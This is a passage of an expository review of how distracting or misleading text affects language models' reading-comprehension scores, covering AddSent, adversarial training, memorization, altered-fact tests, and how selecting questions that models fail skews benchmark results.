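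More reasoning helped with pseudo-words, although it did not help with misleading text. When GPT-4.1 reasoned step by step, its instability on MMLU-Pro fell from 4.3% to 1.3% and its worst-tail degradation fell from 19.7% to 6.4%. We would expect this if the pseudo-words interfered with the model's performance but left its competence intact.

None of these tests gives the model a passage to read, so they show how irrelevant text affects recall and reasoning, and only indirectly how it affects reading. Like gibberish, random web pages and earlier questions from the same test made GPT-5.4 unstable, and even ten tokens of pseudo-words had some effect.

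### How irrelevant text interferes

*The Intrusion Pathway* (Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) looks for the cause inside small open models. The paper distinguishes five kinds of context, with example texts placed before the unfinished sentence "The capital of Germany is". For each kind, it reports the change in the logit of "Berlin", the model's raw score for that word before it turns scores into probabilities. An increase of 1 multiplies the odds of "Berlin" against any word whose logit stays the same by about 2.7. The last column applies this rule.

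| Kind of context | Example | Change in logit | Effect on the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golden (gives the answer) | "Germany's capital city is Berlin." | +4.8 | 122 times higher |
| Counterfactual (contradicts it) | "The capital of Germany is Munich." | −2.6 | 13 times lower |
| Related | "The capital of France is Paris." | +1.8 | 6 times higher |
| Irrelevant, short | "Computers are useful." | −1.1 | 3 times lower |
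| Irrelevant, longer | "Computers perform mathematical simulations efficiently." | −2.3 | 10 times lower |
| Random | "Calculator." | −0.2 | 1.2 times lower |

The longer sentence about computers lowered the logit for "Berlin" almost as much as the false statement about Munich did. The sentence about France raised it, even though it looks like a competing distractor, with similar wording and a wrong answer of the right type. It probably helped by showing the model what kind of answer to give. But a lower logit doesn't necessarily produce a wrong answer, since "Berlin" may still have the highest logit.

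Kukreja and colleagues traced part of the interference to a few attention heads, which bring information from other words to the place where the model predicts the next word. Each head divides a fixed amount of attention among the words. When the sentence about computers came first, some heads gave part of their attention to it, and the words of the question then contributed less to the prediction of "Berlin". The information associated with Germany was still present in the model. So the model made less use of the question, rather than misreading the sentence about computers as a claim about Germany.

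They then blocked about ten heads, roughly 1% of the total, from reading the context when the model produced its answer. Across four tests, this recovered an average of 57% of the accuracy lost to distractors. If distractors lower a model's score from 80 to 60, for example, this brings it back to about 71. Two of the tests were arithmetic problems with irrelevant facts added. The other two gave the models passages to read, and recovery was 48.5% on HotpotQA and 63.3% on PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical abstracts. Blocking 20 heads recovered only 30.5% on average, probably because some of the extra heads also read useful context.

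Blocking heads doesn't teach a model anything, so the models must already have been able to answer many of the questions they got wrong. This is the best evidence here that a system can fail when text is added and still be able to answer the question. The evidence is limited because the method requires someone to mark which part of the input is context, and more than 40% of the drop in score remained.

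Another intervention recovered 97.6%, but it is less informative because it replaced the model's internal state at the point of answering with the state from a run without distractors. That state already contained the result of reading the clean input.

These tests used Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen2.5 7B and Pythia 6.9B, and the analysis of the heads also included GPT-2 XL. All are small models that have not been trained to act as assistants. Larger models may work differently.

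### Old models and large percentages

A low score can also mislead when people apply it to systems that weren't tested. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (Bowman, 2021) uses Jia and Liang's study as its main example. That study tested systems from before researchers trained models on large amounts of general text, but later papers cited it as evidence about "current deep learning systems". The study's best system on questions without distractors had an F1 score of 39 on AddSent. XLNet, a language model from 2019, had already reached 69, roughly halving the error.

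Bowman worries that researchers who exaggerate failures lose credibility with people who can see that current systems work, and leave society less prepared for more capable systems. He asks anyone who reports a failure to state what kind of model failed, whether it is much weaker than the best available models, and whether someone designed the test to trick that model or a similar one.

The abstract of Lee and colleagues' paper reports a drop of "up to 80%" in state-of-the-art models. The distractors were random documents, random chat histories and "hard negatives", meaning text that looks relevant but doesn't help. The largest drop, 80.6%, occurred when the small DeepSeek model with 8 billion parameters was given hard negatives. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average fell by 38.3%.

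The percentage also depends on the type of average. The small model's average over eleven tests fell from 32.4 to 6.3, but this is a harmonic mean, which one very low score can pull down. The model scored only 0.8 on a test of handling retail customers' requests. An ordinary average of the same eleven scores falls 45%, from 48.5 to 26.8.

Only three of the eleven tests involve answering questions from retrieved documents. On one of these, MuSiQue, the small model's score fell from 60.0 to 8.1, a relative drop of 86.5%, which is even larger than the headline figure. So the headline figure fairly describes how this model reads misleading text, but not how the best models read it.

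### What a drop supports

An error is evidence against understanding to the extent that a system without understanding would make it more often than a system with it. Suppose a system that understands a passage falls for a competing distractor 4% of the time, roughly the drop in human accuracy on the altered SQuAD questions, and a system that only matches words falls for it 50% of the time. The word-matching system is then 12.5 times as likely to make the error, so if we thought the two systems equally likely beforehand, a single error would raise the probability of word matching to about 93%.

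Errors caused by irrelevant text are not evidence that a system lacks understanding, because a system that only matches words would find nothing in that text to match. A system that understands is about as likely to make these errors as one that matches words, or more likely. The errors do show that the system's answers are less reliable when the input contains clutter, which matters to anyone who uses it to search through documents.

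Even when a distractor competes with the correct answer, an error shows only that the system did not use the detail that rules out the wrong answer, such as which company made a game. The error is weaker evidence about how the system read the original passage, and it doesn't show that the system couldn't learn to notice such details.

MuSiQue shows how much this can vary between models. According to the appendix of Lee and colleagues' paper, the misleading text here came with the original benchmark.

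| Model | No distractors | Random documents | Random chats | Misleading text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.0 | 73.7 | 69.4 | 45.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 85.0 | 74.0 | 69.4 | 64.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80.0 | 69.0 | 72.3 | 67.2 |
| Qwen3-30B | 75.0 | 64.0 | 63.5 | 22.2 |

Qwen3-30B lost 11 points with random documents and almost 53 with misleading text, so it probably mistook misleading passages for evidence on many questions. DeepSeek-R1 also lost 11 points with random documents but only about 13 with misleading text, so its drop with misleading text may mostly reflect difficulty with long irrelevant text of any kind.

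## Whether a high score with distractors shows understanding

Jia and Liang retrained a BiDAF network on the original SQuAD questions plus copies with a distractor at the end of the passage. The distractors were raw AddSent sentences, before any human editing. The retrained network did well on AddSent but not on AddSentMod, which puts the distractor at the front of the passage and uses new fake answers, such as Charles Babbage instead of Jeff Dean. The table compares the retrained network with one trained on the original questions alone.

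| Test | Trained on original questions | Trained with distractors too | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original items | 75.8 | 75.1 | −0.7 |
| AddSent | 34.8 | 70.4 | +35.6 |
| AddSentMod | 34.3 | 39.2 | +4.9 |

The gain on AddSentMod was only about 14% of the gain on AddSent. A network that had learned to check which quarterback the question was about would have handled distractors naming Babbage as well as those naming Dean.

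Jia and Liang suggest that the network had only learned to ignore the last sentence and reject the usual fake answers. It can't have ignored the last sentence every time, because that sentence sometimes contains the real answer. If the last sentence contained the answer to even a tenth of the questions, a network that always skipped it would have lost seven or eight points on the original items, but this one lost only 0.7. More likely, the network learned to skip the last sentence when it had some other sign of being a distractor, such as a stock name or a close resemblance to the question.

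### Varying the position and the fake answers

In *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training*, Wang and Bansal blamed the uniform training data and tried to make it more varied. They trained a stronger version of BiDAF on data in which a fifth of the items had distractors. For one model, these were ordinary AddSent items. For another, they put each distractor at a random place in the passage and took its fake answer from the thousands of real SQuAD answers of the same type. The F1 scores were as follows.

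| Training data | Original items | Distractor at end (AddSent) | At front | At random place | At front, new fake answers (AddSentMod) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD only | 84.7 | 42.5 | 41.5 | 40.5 | 42.0 |
| With AddSent items | 83.8 | 79.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 46.9 |
| With varied items | 83.5 | 77.0 | 77.5 | 76.0 | 77.1 |

The distractor's position affected the AddSent-trained model more than the fake answers did. Moving the distractor to the front lowered the model's score by 27.6 points, and also changing the fake answers lowered it by another 5.1. The model trained on varied items scored about the same on all four distractor tests.

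Wang and Bansal also trained a model on passages with distractors only in the middle. It scored between 74 and 75 whether the distractors in the test passages were at the front or the end, so it had learned something about the sentences themselves, not just their position.

It is less clear what the model had learned, because AddSent's substitution rules produced every distractor in both training and testing. A model could score well by rejecting any sentence that nearly repeats the question but changes a name, number or adjective. This is closer to reading than skipping the last sentence is, since a sentence about a different person usually does answer a different question. But the study used no other kind of distractor, so the improvement may not extend beyond AddSent's substitutions.

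Their best model, which also received markers for synonyms and antonyms, scored 78.9 on AddSent. Only a third of its remaining errors came from the distractor, and almost two thirds were on questions it also got wrong without one. Its AddSent score therefore mostly measured the same thing as its clean score. A system that gets part of its clean score from surface cues will keep those points on AddSent once it has learned to ignore the added sentence.

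A gain is more informative if the training included no distractors. *Adversarial Training for Machine Reading Comprehension with Virtual Embeddings* (2021) describes training a RoBERTa model with small disturbances to the numbers that represent each word. Its F1 on AddSent and AddOneSent rose by about 5%. Familiarity with AddSent's sentences can't explain this gain, but the gain is modest, and *Improving Machine Reading Comprehension via Adversarial Training* (2019) concluded that a similar method improved ordinary scores but did not defend against such distractors.

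### Recent training against distractors

Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh nearly closed the gap between clean and AddSent scores in January 2026, but their training and test items came from the same generator. They trained ELECTRA models on 1,779 AddSent items, almost exactly half of the 3,560 rows in the public AddSent file, and don't explain how they divided the file. Each altered question has about four versions, counting the original, so if they split the file at random, roughly nine in ten of the altered test items would have had another version of the same question in the training half.

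After training, their smaller model, with 14 million parameters, scored 66.6 exact match on AddSent, up from 54.0, but its score on ordinary items fell from 78.2 to 62.9. A reader wouldn't find passages easier with a misleading sentence added, so the model had probably learned features of the AddSent file, or even particular questions in it.

The larger model, with 110 million parameters, improved on both kinds of item. But when Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh added 715 distractors of other kinds to the model's training data, its AddSent score fell from 88.4 to 86.1. The drop would make sense if part of the higher score came from familiarity with AddSent's style. They did not test either model on a changed attack, and they list tests on other adversarial datasets as future work.

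There seem to be no published AddSent or AddOneSent scores for the leading language models of 2025 and 2026. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta's models of that year still did substantially worse on Adversarial SQuAD than on ordinary questions. A high score from a newer model would be hard to interpret, because the items and their answers have been public since 2017 and the model may have seen them in training.

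Developers now also train language models on subtler distractors. *Evidence-State Rewards for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026) describes 6,000 training examples made from HotpotQA, MuSiQue and a similar dataset. Some of the added passages share names or answer types with the correct chain of reasoning but lead to a wrong conclusion. If a model trained this way does well on tests with similar passages, testers would again have to find out whether it had learned to read more carefully or only to recognize such passages.

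*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), from the Russian technology company Yandex, reports a different kind of improvement. The language model's long training texts at first included many questions about supplied documents, which made it depend too heavily on whatever documents it received. When Yandex put related documents that did not contain the answer before factual questions, scores fell by 30–40% relative to scores without documents. Training on examples with irrelevant documents cut the loss to 10%. For example, a model that answered 60% of the questions correctly without documents would have scored 36–42% with them before this training and 54% after it.

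Answering correctly when none of the documents contain the answer is useful for a search assistant, but it isn't evidence of better reading, because the model had to recall the answer. A model that ignored every document would have scored just as well on this test, but it would have failed any test that required it to find an answer in a passage.

### When an attack stops working

A model can also pass a distractor test without being trained against it, because it lacks the weakness the distractors exploit. In *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Bhuiya, Schlegel and Winkler found this with AddDoc, the 2019 set of paragraphs that resemble the question's wording. The same models did worse with the study's own false chains of reasoning, like the one about a remake of the wrong company's driving game. The table gives F1 scores on HotpotQA questions. Clean scores differ between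 the two tests because they used different questions and prompts.

| Model | Clean | With AddDoc | Clean | With false chains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 50.3 | 51.7 | 45.8 | 33.8 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 58.0 | 58.0 | 68.1 | 48.4 |
| Llama-2-70B | 53.9 | 54.6 | 67.7 | 53.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | not tested | not tested | 77.2 | 52.7 |

False chains lowered Llama-2-13B's score by 12 points, though someone who had seen only the AddDoc results might have concluded that it could tell relevant paragraphs from misleading ones. GPT-4 did better on a sample of 250 questions, where its F1 fell from 87.1 to 79.9 with two fake paragraphs and from 91.1 to 77.0 with four.

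Bhuiya and colleagues also tested Longformer, an older type of model that they had trained on HotpotQA. In one version of the test, all the fake paragraphs imitated the last step of the question, where the answer is, so more of them resembled the sentence with the correct answer. Longformer lost 23.7 points on this version, compared with 19.9 otherwise. The language models all lost less on it than on the mixed version; GPT-3.5, for example, lost 16.1 points instead of 24.4. The distractors that lower one type of model's score the most can therefore be easier for another type.

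It is hard to say what counts as a high score on these items. Five people each answered 49 of the questions, using only the relevant lines of the real and fake paragraphs. On average they got 70.6% right, and combining their answers by a voting rule gave 84.6%. At least one person was right on 95.9% of the questions. Bhuiya and colleagues conclude that the fake paragraphs don't cause people difficulty. But nobody answered the same questions without the fake lines, so the study can't show how many points people lost because of them. The scoring also counted an answer as wrong if the person marked the question as contradictory.

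The language models in this study date from 2023 and early 2024, and nobody appears to have repeated the test on current ones.

### Correct answers that skip a step

Bhuiya and colleagues also tested, without adding distractors, whether Llama-2-13B got its correct answers in the intended way. One HotpotQA question asks which government position was held by the woman who played Corliss Archer in the film *Kiss and Tell*. A reader has to work out that the actress was Shirley Temple, and then that Temple was Chief of Protocol. The researchers asked the model 1,000 such two-step questions, and also asked about each step separately.

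| Whole question | Separate steps | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Both right | 41.4% |
| Right | At least one wrong | 10.7% |
| Wrong | Both right | 25% |

The model answered 52.1% of the questions correctly, but in about a fifth of those cases (10.7% of all questions) it got at least one of the two steps wrong. For earlier models trained on HotpotQA, that share was close to half. Some of these cases may be slips on the separate steps, but others suggest that the model reached the answer by a shortcut. On a quarter of the questions, the model answered both steps correctly but failed to combine them. On the remaining 23% or so, it got both the whole question and at least one step wrong.

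They then removed the paragraph that links the two steps. In the example, this would leave a paragraph about Shirley Temple's career but nothing about who played Corliss Archer. Llama-2-13B still scored 44.2 F1, compared with 68.7 on a slightly different set of questions with all the paragraphs present. It may have used surface cues or remembered the missing fact. Many correct answers on this dataset are therefore not evidence that the model combined the paragraphs. But the result doesn't show that it couldn't combine them when it had both, because Min and colleagues found that people also keep most of their score when a paragraph is missing.

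### Why passing is weaker evidence than failing

Bhuiya and colleagues say attacks such as AddDoc have only "negative predictive power". A drop in score counts against a model, but if the score doesn't drop, the attack may be a poor test of that model.

Passing an item with a distractor is some evidence of understanding. Suppose a system that understands a passage chooses a competing distractor 4% of the time, and a system that only matches words chooses it 50% of the time. The system that understands is 0.96 / 0.50 = 1.92 times as likely to pass an item. One pass is therefore weak evidence compared with one failure, which favors word matching by 12.5 to 1. But ten passes in a row favor understanding by 1.92¹⁰, or about 680 to 1, if the items are independent. A high score over hundreds of such items would be very strong evidence against word matching.

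A system might follow a chain of facts but overlook conditions, such as which company made the game. Word-matching distractors like AddDoc's might fool it only 4% of the time, as often as they fool a system that understands. Both systems are then equally likely to pass, so the likelihood ratio is 1, even after a thousand items. A high score is therefore evidence only against shortcuts that the distractors would have defeated, and adding more distractors of the same kind doesn't help rule out the others.

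Training a model on distractors further weakens the evidence that a high score shows understanding. BiDAF's 70.4 on AddSent would have been good evidence against word matching if the network had never seen a distractor. But it was trained on them, so it could have scored well by learning to recognize them, and a test with the same distractors can't detect that shortcut.

### Models that already know the passage

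Models can also answer from memory, which ordinary distractors don't prevent. SQuAD's passages come from Wikipedia, which most language models are trained on. A model that has memorized John Elway's age in Super Bowl XXXIII can reject the distractor's answer, Jeff Dean, without reading the passage.

Suppose a model has memorized the answers to 40% of the questions and always gives them, and distractors cause it to answer half of the rest incorrectly. It will score 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 70%. If the testers remove the questions with memorized answers, its score falls to 50%, although its response to distractors hasn't changed.

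Wu and colleagues tested four small OLMo models without the passages. The models correctly answered between 2.4% and 5.8% of SQuAD questions and between 2.8% and 9.3% of HotpotQA questions. These shares are too small to explain much of a high score. But larger models can answer far more questions from memory, as Jenkins and colleagues found when they tested Gemini 3 Flash on HotpotQA without passages.

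Familiarity with a passage may also help a model that can't recall the answer. This could explain why the models in Wu and colleagues' study did worse on passages that differed more from the Wikipedia text in their training data. For the OLMo models, accuracy fell by an average of about 6.6 percentage points for each drop of 0.1 in similarity, on a scale where 1 is the closest match. The fall was about 8.4 points on a later version of SQuAD that includes unanswerable questions, but only 2.4 on HotpotQA. Asking the models to reason step by step didn't remove the effect.

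The more and less familiar passages came from different articles and had different questions, so something other than familiarity could account for part of the decline. People's accuracy didn't fall in the same way, which makes it less likely that the edited passages were simply harder. Wu and colleagues needed access to the training data, so they tested only small open models, with at most 13 billion parameters. They also added no misleading text of their own, so the results don't show how much familiarity protects a model from distractors. But the results do suggest that a high score on SQuAD's original passages could overstate how well a model reads new ones.

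### Tests with altered facts

One way to rule out memory is to change the facts so that a remembered answer is wrong. *CRiT-QA* (Yun, Kwon and Kim, 2026) did this with questions from MuSiQue. It kept each question but used a language model to replace the answer to each step with an invented one and rewrite the paragraphs to match. For example, one question asks which county contains Mark Dismore's birthplace. The real answer is Hancock County, Indiana, but an altered version could have him born in an invented town in an invented county.

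They then added false chains. A three-step question gets three false chains, each of which leaves the correct chain at a different step and offers wrong answers of the expected type. Of the newer tests, this one is the closest to the test by Bhuiya and colleagues, though its questions and method are different. The F1 scores for two models were as follows.

| Text given with the question | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Qwen2.5-7B |
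|---|---|---|
| Original paragraphs | 74.0 | 47.4 |
| Altered paragraphs | 62.0 | 31.2 |
| Altered paragraphs and false chains | 57.3 | 25.2 |
| None, scored against the altered answers | 1.7 | 1.3 |

The last row confirms that the models couldn't get the altered answers from memory. For both models, altering the facts lowered the score more than adding the false chains did. Altering the facts lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by 12 points. Adding the false chains lowered it by 4.7 points if its score in that condition was 57.3, or by 8.1 points if it was 53.9, the figure in the paper's main results.

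Yun and colleagues attribute the 12-point drop to the difficulty of overriding remembered facts. If they are right, some of Gemini's 74.0 on the original paragraphs came from memory, and a distractor test on those paragraphs would have overstated its reading comprehension. But a language model rewrote the paragraphs, and the paper reports no human scores, so faulty items may account for some of the drop. Yun and colleagues also warn that the generated text may have a recognizable style that helps models pick out the right paragraphs, which would make the drop smaller.

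Gemini 2.5 Pro lost far fewer points to false chains than GPT-3.5, which lost 24 in the earlier study. This may reflect real progress, but the two tests differ too much to tell. The newer models still have trouble with the combined test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 49.0 F1 on it, compared with 70.7 on the standard MuSiQue questions. Its score fell from 52.8 on questions with two steps to 36.1 on those with four, but questions with more steps also come with more false chains, so the two causes are hard to separate.

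Altered facts and Yandex's irrelevant documents reveal opposite faults. A model that ignored every document would lose no accuracy on Yandex's test but score close to zero on CRiT-QA. A model that relied on every document could do well on altered paragraphs until the false chains were added. Good scores on both tests would show that a model uses documents when they contain the answer and ignores them when they don't, which neither score could show alone.

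## How choosing questions that a model fails changes what is measured

Test makers can make a reading test harder without writing better distractors, by selecting material that models get wrong. AddOneSent gives every system the same added sentence, while AddSent picks the sentence that lowers each system's score most. Other test makers run a reference model on a pool of questions and keep only the ones it gets wrong. They may add no text, but the reference model's mistakes determine which questions the test contains.

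Benchmark makers often select questions that a model fails. The makers of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions, rejected any question that a leading model answered correctly, according to the University of Sydney's *AI is failing Humanity's Last Exam* (2026). When the test came out in early 2025, GPT-4o scored 2.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1% and o1 8%. Most people would also find the questions very hard, but this screening would have led to low scores for the models used in it even if the questions had been easy.

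### A test made from one model's mistakes

Suppose two models each answer 800 of 1,000 questions correctly, and their errors are independent, so the questions that one model misses are no harder than the rest for the other. If a test maker keeps only the 200 questions that the first model missed, the first model scores 0% on the new test and the second scores 80%, although the two models are equally good. If the test maker had used the second model to select the questions, the scores would be reversed.

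Real models tend to share some errors, which lowers the second model's score. The table adds three more hypothetical models.

| Model | Score on all 1,000 | Errors among the 200 kept | Score on the 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 80% | 200 | 0% |
| Equal model, independent errors | 80% | 40 | 80% |
| Equal model, 120 errors shared | 80% | 120 | 40% |
| Better model, all 100 errors shared | 90% | 100 | 50% |
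| Weaker model, independent errors | 70% | 60 | 70% |

The better model correctly answers half of the questions that the reference model gets wrong, and all of the questions that the reference model gets right. It scores 20 points higher than the weaker model on the full set but 20 points lower on the selected questions. Models score higher on the selected questions when their mistakes differ from the reference model's, whether or not they make fewer mistakes overall.

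The reference model scores zero on the 200 selected questions only if it repeats its answers. If its errors were random slips, it would get about 160 right on a second try, and the selected questions would be no harder for it than the rest.

### The objection and the reply

*What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (Bowman and Dahl, 2021) argues that collecting examples that current models fail is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a useful benchmark. Test makers can improve the questions, check the answers more carefully and collect more data without consulting a model. Selecting questions that a model fails can also remove those that test skills the model already has, so the remaining questions may no longer cover the ability that the test is supposed to measure.

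For example, suppose the 1,000 questions include 500 about dates, 300 about pronouns and 200 about causes. The reference model misses 5, 55 and 140 of them, respectively. Dates make up half of the original test but only 2.5% of the selected test, which keeps only the 200 questions the reference model missed. A new model that fails every date question and answers 90% of the others correctly would score 45% on the original test but about 88% on the selected one, where failing the date questions barely affects the score.

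Bowman and Dahl also worry that researchers could top such a leaderboard by, for instance, avoiding the reference model's training data so that their own model makes different mistakes. The new mistakes would go unnoticed because the test lacks the questions that would reveal them.

The argument for choosing questions that a model fails is that easy questions hide weaknesses. This is the rationale for Dynabench, a platform where people write questions to fool a model. Bowman and Dahl quote its documentation's objections that "benchmarks saturate" (scores reach the maximum) and "benchmarks have artifacts" (surface cues give answers away). In *Beat the AI* (2020), Bartolo and colleagues applied the same approach to reading passages and produced a dataset called AdversarialQA.

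The reply has some merit. Suppose 900 of 1,000 questions are so easy that two models answer all of them correctly, and on the other 100 the first model gets 80 right and the second gets 40. Their overall scores of 98% and 94% look similar, though the second model misses three times as many questions as the first. Small differences between high scores are also hard to detect. Bowman and Dahl point out that going from 98% to 98.1% removes the same share of errors as going from 80% to 81%, but takes about a hundred times as much test data to measure reliably.

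They agree that the standard tests have these faults, and they also want harder questions. They object to Dynabench's use of a particular model's failures to decide which questions count as hard. The need for hard questions doesn't justify a ranking that puts the reference model last because the questions were chosen from those it failed.

### Eighteen reference models

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, tested how much the choice of reference model matters. They used a filter called AFLite, which trains many simple classifiers on a model's internal representations of the questions and removes the questions that a set share of the classifiers get right. It repeats this until there are few easy questions left to remove.

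They ran the filter with 18 reference models on four datasets. MNLI and SNLI test whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, while Cosmos QA and SocialIQA are multiple-choice tests of common sense. The team then scored all 18 models on every filtered set.

Filtering with stronger reference models generally left questions that were harder for all the models. Most of the models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI set, but none scored above 45% on the questions left by the strongest reference model. Guessing among the three possible answers would give about 33%.

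The ranking of the models changed with the reference model, especially on MNLI and SNLI. Part of this is probably noise, since the scores were within about ten points of each other and a few different answers could reorder them. But when the filter used the same base model as the system being tested, that system usually fell several places and never rose. The only systems that did not fall were the weakest, which were already at the bottom of the ranking.

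Filtering also favored items on which people disagreed. Five people had labeled each MNLI and SNLI test item, and their agreement was lower on the items that remained after filtering with stronger reference models. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether these items were difficult, ambiguous or mislabeled.

Selecting questions that a model fails would raise the share of mislabeled ones. Suppose 50 of 1,000 questions are mislabeled, and a model correctly answers 90% of the other 950. It misses 95 of those and is marked wrong on all 50 mislabeled questions, which make up 34% of its 145 "failures." If a stronger model correctly answers 98% of the 950, it misses only 19, and mislabeled questions make up 72% of its failures, so the questions it fails need more careful checking.

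### Questions written to fool a model

For AdversarialQA, crowdworkers wrote new questions in the SQuAD format instead of filtering existing ones. As they wrote, they saw immediately whether a model could answer each question, and they had an incentive to fool it. Bartolo and colleagues collected separate sets of questions written against BiDAF, BERT-Large and RoBERTa-Large.

Phang and colleagues trained models on ordinary SQuAD questions and tested them on all three sets. The questions written against stronger models were generally harder for every model, including those the writers had not tried to fool. Almost all the models still scored above 20 F1, and the stronger ones tended to do better. So human writers seem to have found difficulties that many models share, which supports the case for *Beat the AI*.

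The reference models also seemed to lose more accuracy than the others, but the evidence is thin because only two of the tested models, BERT-Large and RoBERTa-Large, had been reference models. The effect was clearer on ANLI, a set of inference questions that people wrote in the same way. RoBERTa-Large scored well below chance in the rounds that used it as the reference, so its score there can't measure how much it understood.

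### Real edits to Wikipedia

Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2026), in *Beyond Static Synthetic Noise*, give an example of how much selection can add to a reported loss. They replaced SQuAD passages with other versions from Wikipedia's edit history that still contained the answer.

Ordinary edits sometimes create a competing distractor. One passage lists University of Chicago alumni in business, including Jon Corzine, a former CEO of Goldman Sachs. A longer version adds Jon Winkelried, a former chief operating officer of Goldman Sachs who became CEO of another firm. Asked which Goldman Sachs CEO went to the university, GPT-3.5 answered Corzine when given the shorter version and Winkelried when given the longer one.

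Most edits did little harm. Wu and colleagues first tested BERT and similar models, called encoder models, on every question that remained after the edits. The largest loss of F1 was 3.06%, on the answerable questions in SQuAD 2.0, a version of the dataset that also includes unanswerable ones. They then made two challenge sets, of 234 and 442 questions, using only questions that at least one encoder model had answered correctly before the edits and incorrectly after them. On these sets, large language models lost between 4.4% and 28.28%.

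The two maximum losses come from different questions, models and scores, so they don't show that language models are nine times as fragile as encoder models. The language models got credit if their response contained a correct answer anywhere, whereas F1 penalizes extra words. Both losses are also percentages of the starting score, which was low for Falcon-7B. Its 28.28% loss was a drop of 9.28 points, from 32.81 to 23.53. The larger Falcon-40B lost only 4.68% on the same questions.

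Wu and colleagues measured the F1 of DeBERTa-large, an encoder model, on both unselected and selected questions, so its results give a better idea of what selection does. Its F1 fell by 0.52% on the unselected SQuAD 1.1 questions and by 15.16% on the selected ones. Selection itself guaranteed part of the larger drop, because DeBERTa-large was one of the models whose failures were used to choose the questions.

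The selection rule also determined which version of a passage was called the original. For each pair of versions, the researchers counted how many times the encoder models went from right to wrong in each direction, then ordered the versions in the direction with more failures. An edit that had helped the models could therefore enter the challenge set in reverse, as a change that hurt them. Even if Wikipedia's edits helped and hurt equally often, this rule would produce a set in which the "edited" passages were harder.

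The language models were not used to select the questions, so selection did not guarantee their losses as it did for the encoder models. If the two types of model made unrelated errors, selection should have had little effect on the language models' scores. The losses suggest that both types have trouble with some of the same changes, or that some of the selected questions are bad for any reader.

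Wu and colleagues checked how many questions were bad by having people answer 210 that encoder models had failed after an edit. People could still answer 86% of them. Of the 29 they could not, 26 had no answer in the passage, and people might have missed these in the original version too. The sample came from encoder failures in general, so the rate for the two challenge sets could differ somewhat.

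The same study reports that people correctly answered only 28% of a sample of 50 items from a version of AddSent. GPT-3.5 had failed all 50 of these items, while the 86% came from items that encoder models had failed. Neither figure is the share of sound items in a whole test, and the difference between them may come partly from using different models to select the items.

### Distractors that adapt to the model

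AddSent chooses among a few existing sentences. *Adaptive Distraction* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses a search that generates new ones, with each step guided by the model's answers. The abstract reports an average drop in performance of more than 45% on four multiple-choice tests. These tests have no passage to read, so the results concern distraction in general.

An earlier version of the study, *Breaking Focus* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), explains the search in detail. One language model writes an addition to the question that is meant to make a particular wrong option attractive. A separate check discards additions that change the question's meaning. The target model then answers the new question five times. If r is the share of correct answers and d is the number of additions so far, the search gives the question this value:

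Value = exp(2 / r) / d

The search continues from the question with the highest value. After one addition, a question has a value of about 12 if the target still answers it correctly four times out of five, and about 22,000 if the target is right only once in five. The search therefore almost always builds on the additions that have lowered the target's accuracy the most. When all five answers are wrong, it saves the question and stops working on it.

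One question is "Where does it never ever stop raining?", and the correct option is that no such place exists. The search added sentences about a city known for overcast skies and about frequent rain in the tropics. A small model, Gemma-2-2B, then chose England.

In the largest experiment, Huang and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as the target and also gave the resulting questions to other models. The table compares the accuracy of GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-8B, in percent.

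| Test | GPT-4o-mini, original | Llama-3.1-8B, original | GPT-4o-mini, altered | Llama-3.1-8B, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 85.7 | 75.3 | 22.0 | 23.0 |
| OpenbookQA | 89.7 | 80.7 | 22.8 | 21.2 |
| TruthfulQA | 60.7 | 57.0 | 16.0 | 28.3 |
| MMLU | 78.7 | 69.7 | 25.5 | 30.0 |

GPT-4o-mini led on all four original tests but fell behind on three of the altered ones, as we would expect if the search had found its particular weak points. But most of the drop in scores was evidently not specific to GPT-4o-mini, since Llama also lost between 29 and 60 points and the much stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 87.7 to 64.5 on MMLU.

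The search itself lowered scores substantially. Seven models averaged 84.3% on a sample of original questions, 77.4% when Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a distraction in a single attempt, and 32.3% when the distractions came from the search. Some of the gap between the last two figures may be due to different writers, but the drop of about 7 points from a single attempt seems closer to the effect of an ordinary distracting remark.

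The large drops in score also depend on which questions the search saved. In one trial without screening, the search succeeded on 59% of questions. If a model answered 20% of those correctly after the additions and 90% of the rest, it would score about 49% on the whole set (0.59 × 20 + 0.41 × 90), but only 20% on a test limited to the questions where the search succeeded.

Five students checked 800 of the altered questions and judged that the correct answer was unchanged in 91% to 99% of them, depending on the test. The students did not take the tests under the same conditions as the models, so nobody knows how far the additions would have lowered human scores.

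### Using people to define difficulty

A question that no one can answer is a perfect success for a test maker who looks only at model failures. Sung, Gor and colleagues (2024), in *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?*, propose a measure called AdvScore that avoids this by requiring skilled people to do better than skilled models. For each question it combines three quantities:

AdvScore = μ / (1 + δ) × (1 + κ)

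Here μ is the probability that skilled people answer correctly minus the probability that skilled models do. A statistical model of ability and difficulty estimates both probabilities. The discount δ measures how much the most expert people differ in their chances of answering correctly, which may mean the question is ambiguous. The bonus κ ranges from 0 to 1 and is higher when the question separates strong answerers from weak ones.

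Suppose people have a 90% chance of answering a question correctly and models have a 60% chance, with expert disagreement δ = 0.1 and κ = 0.5. The score is 0.3 / 1.1 × 1.5, or 0.41. If δ were 0.4, the score would be 0.32. Disagreement can lower the score by at most a third, because δ cannot exceed 0.5, so someone still has to read the questions.

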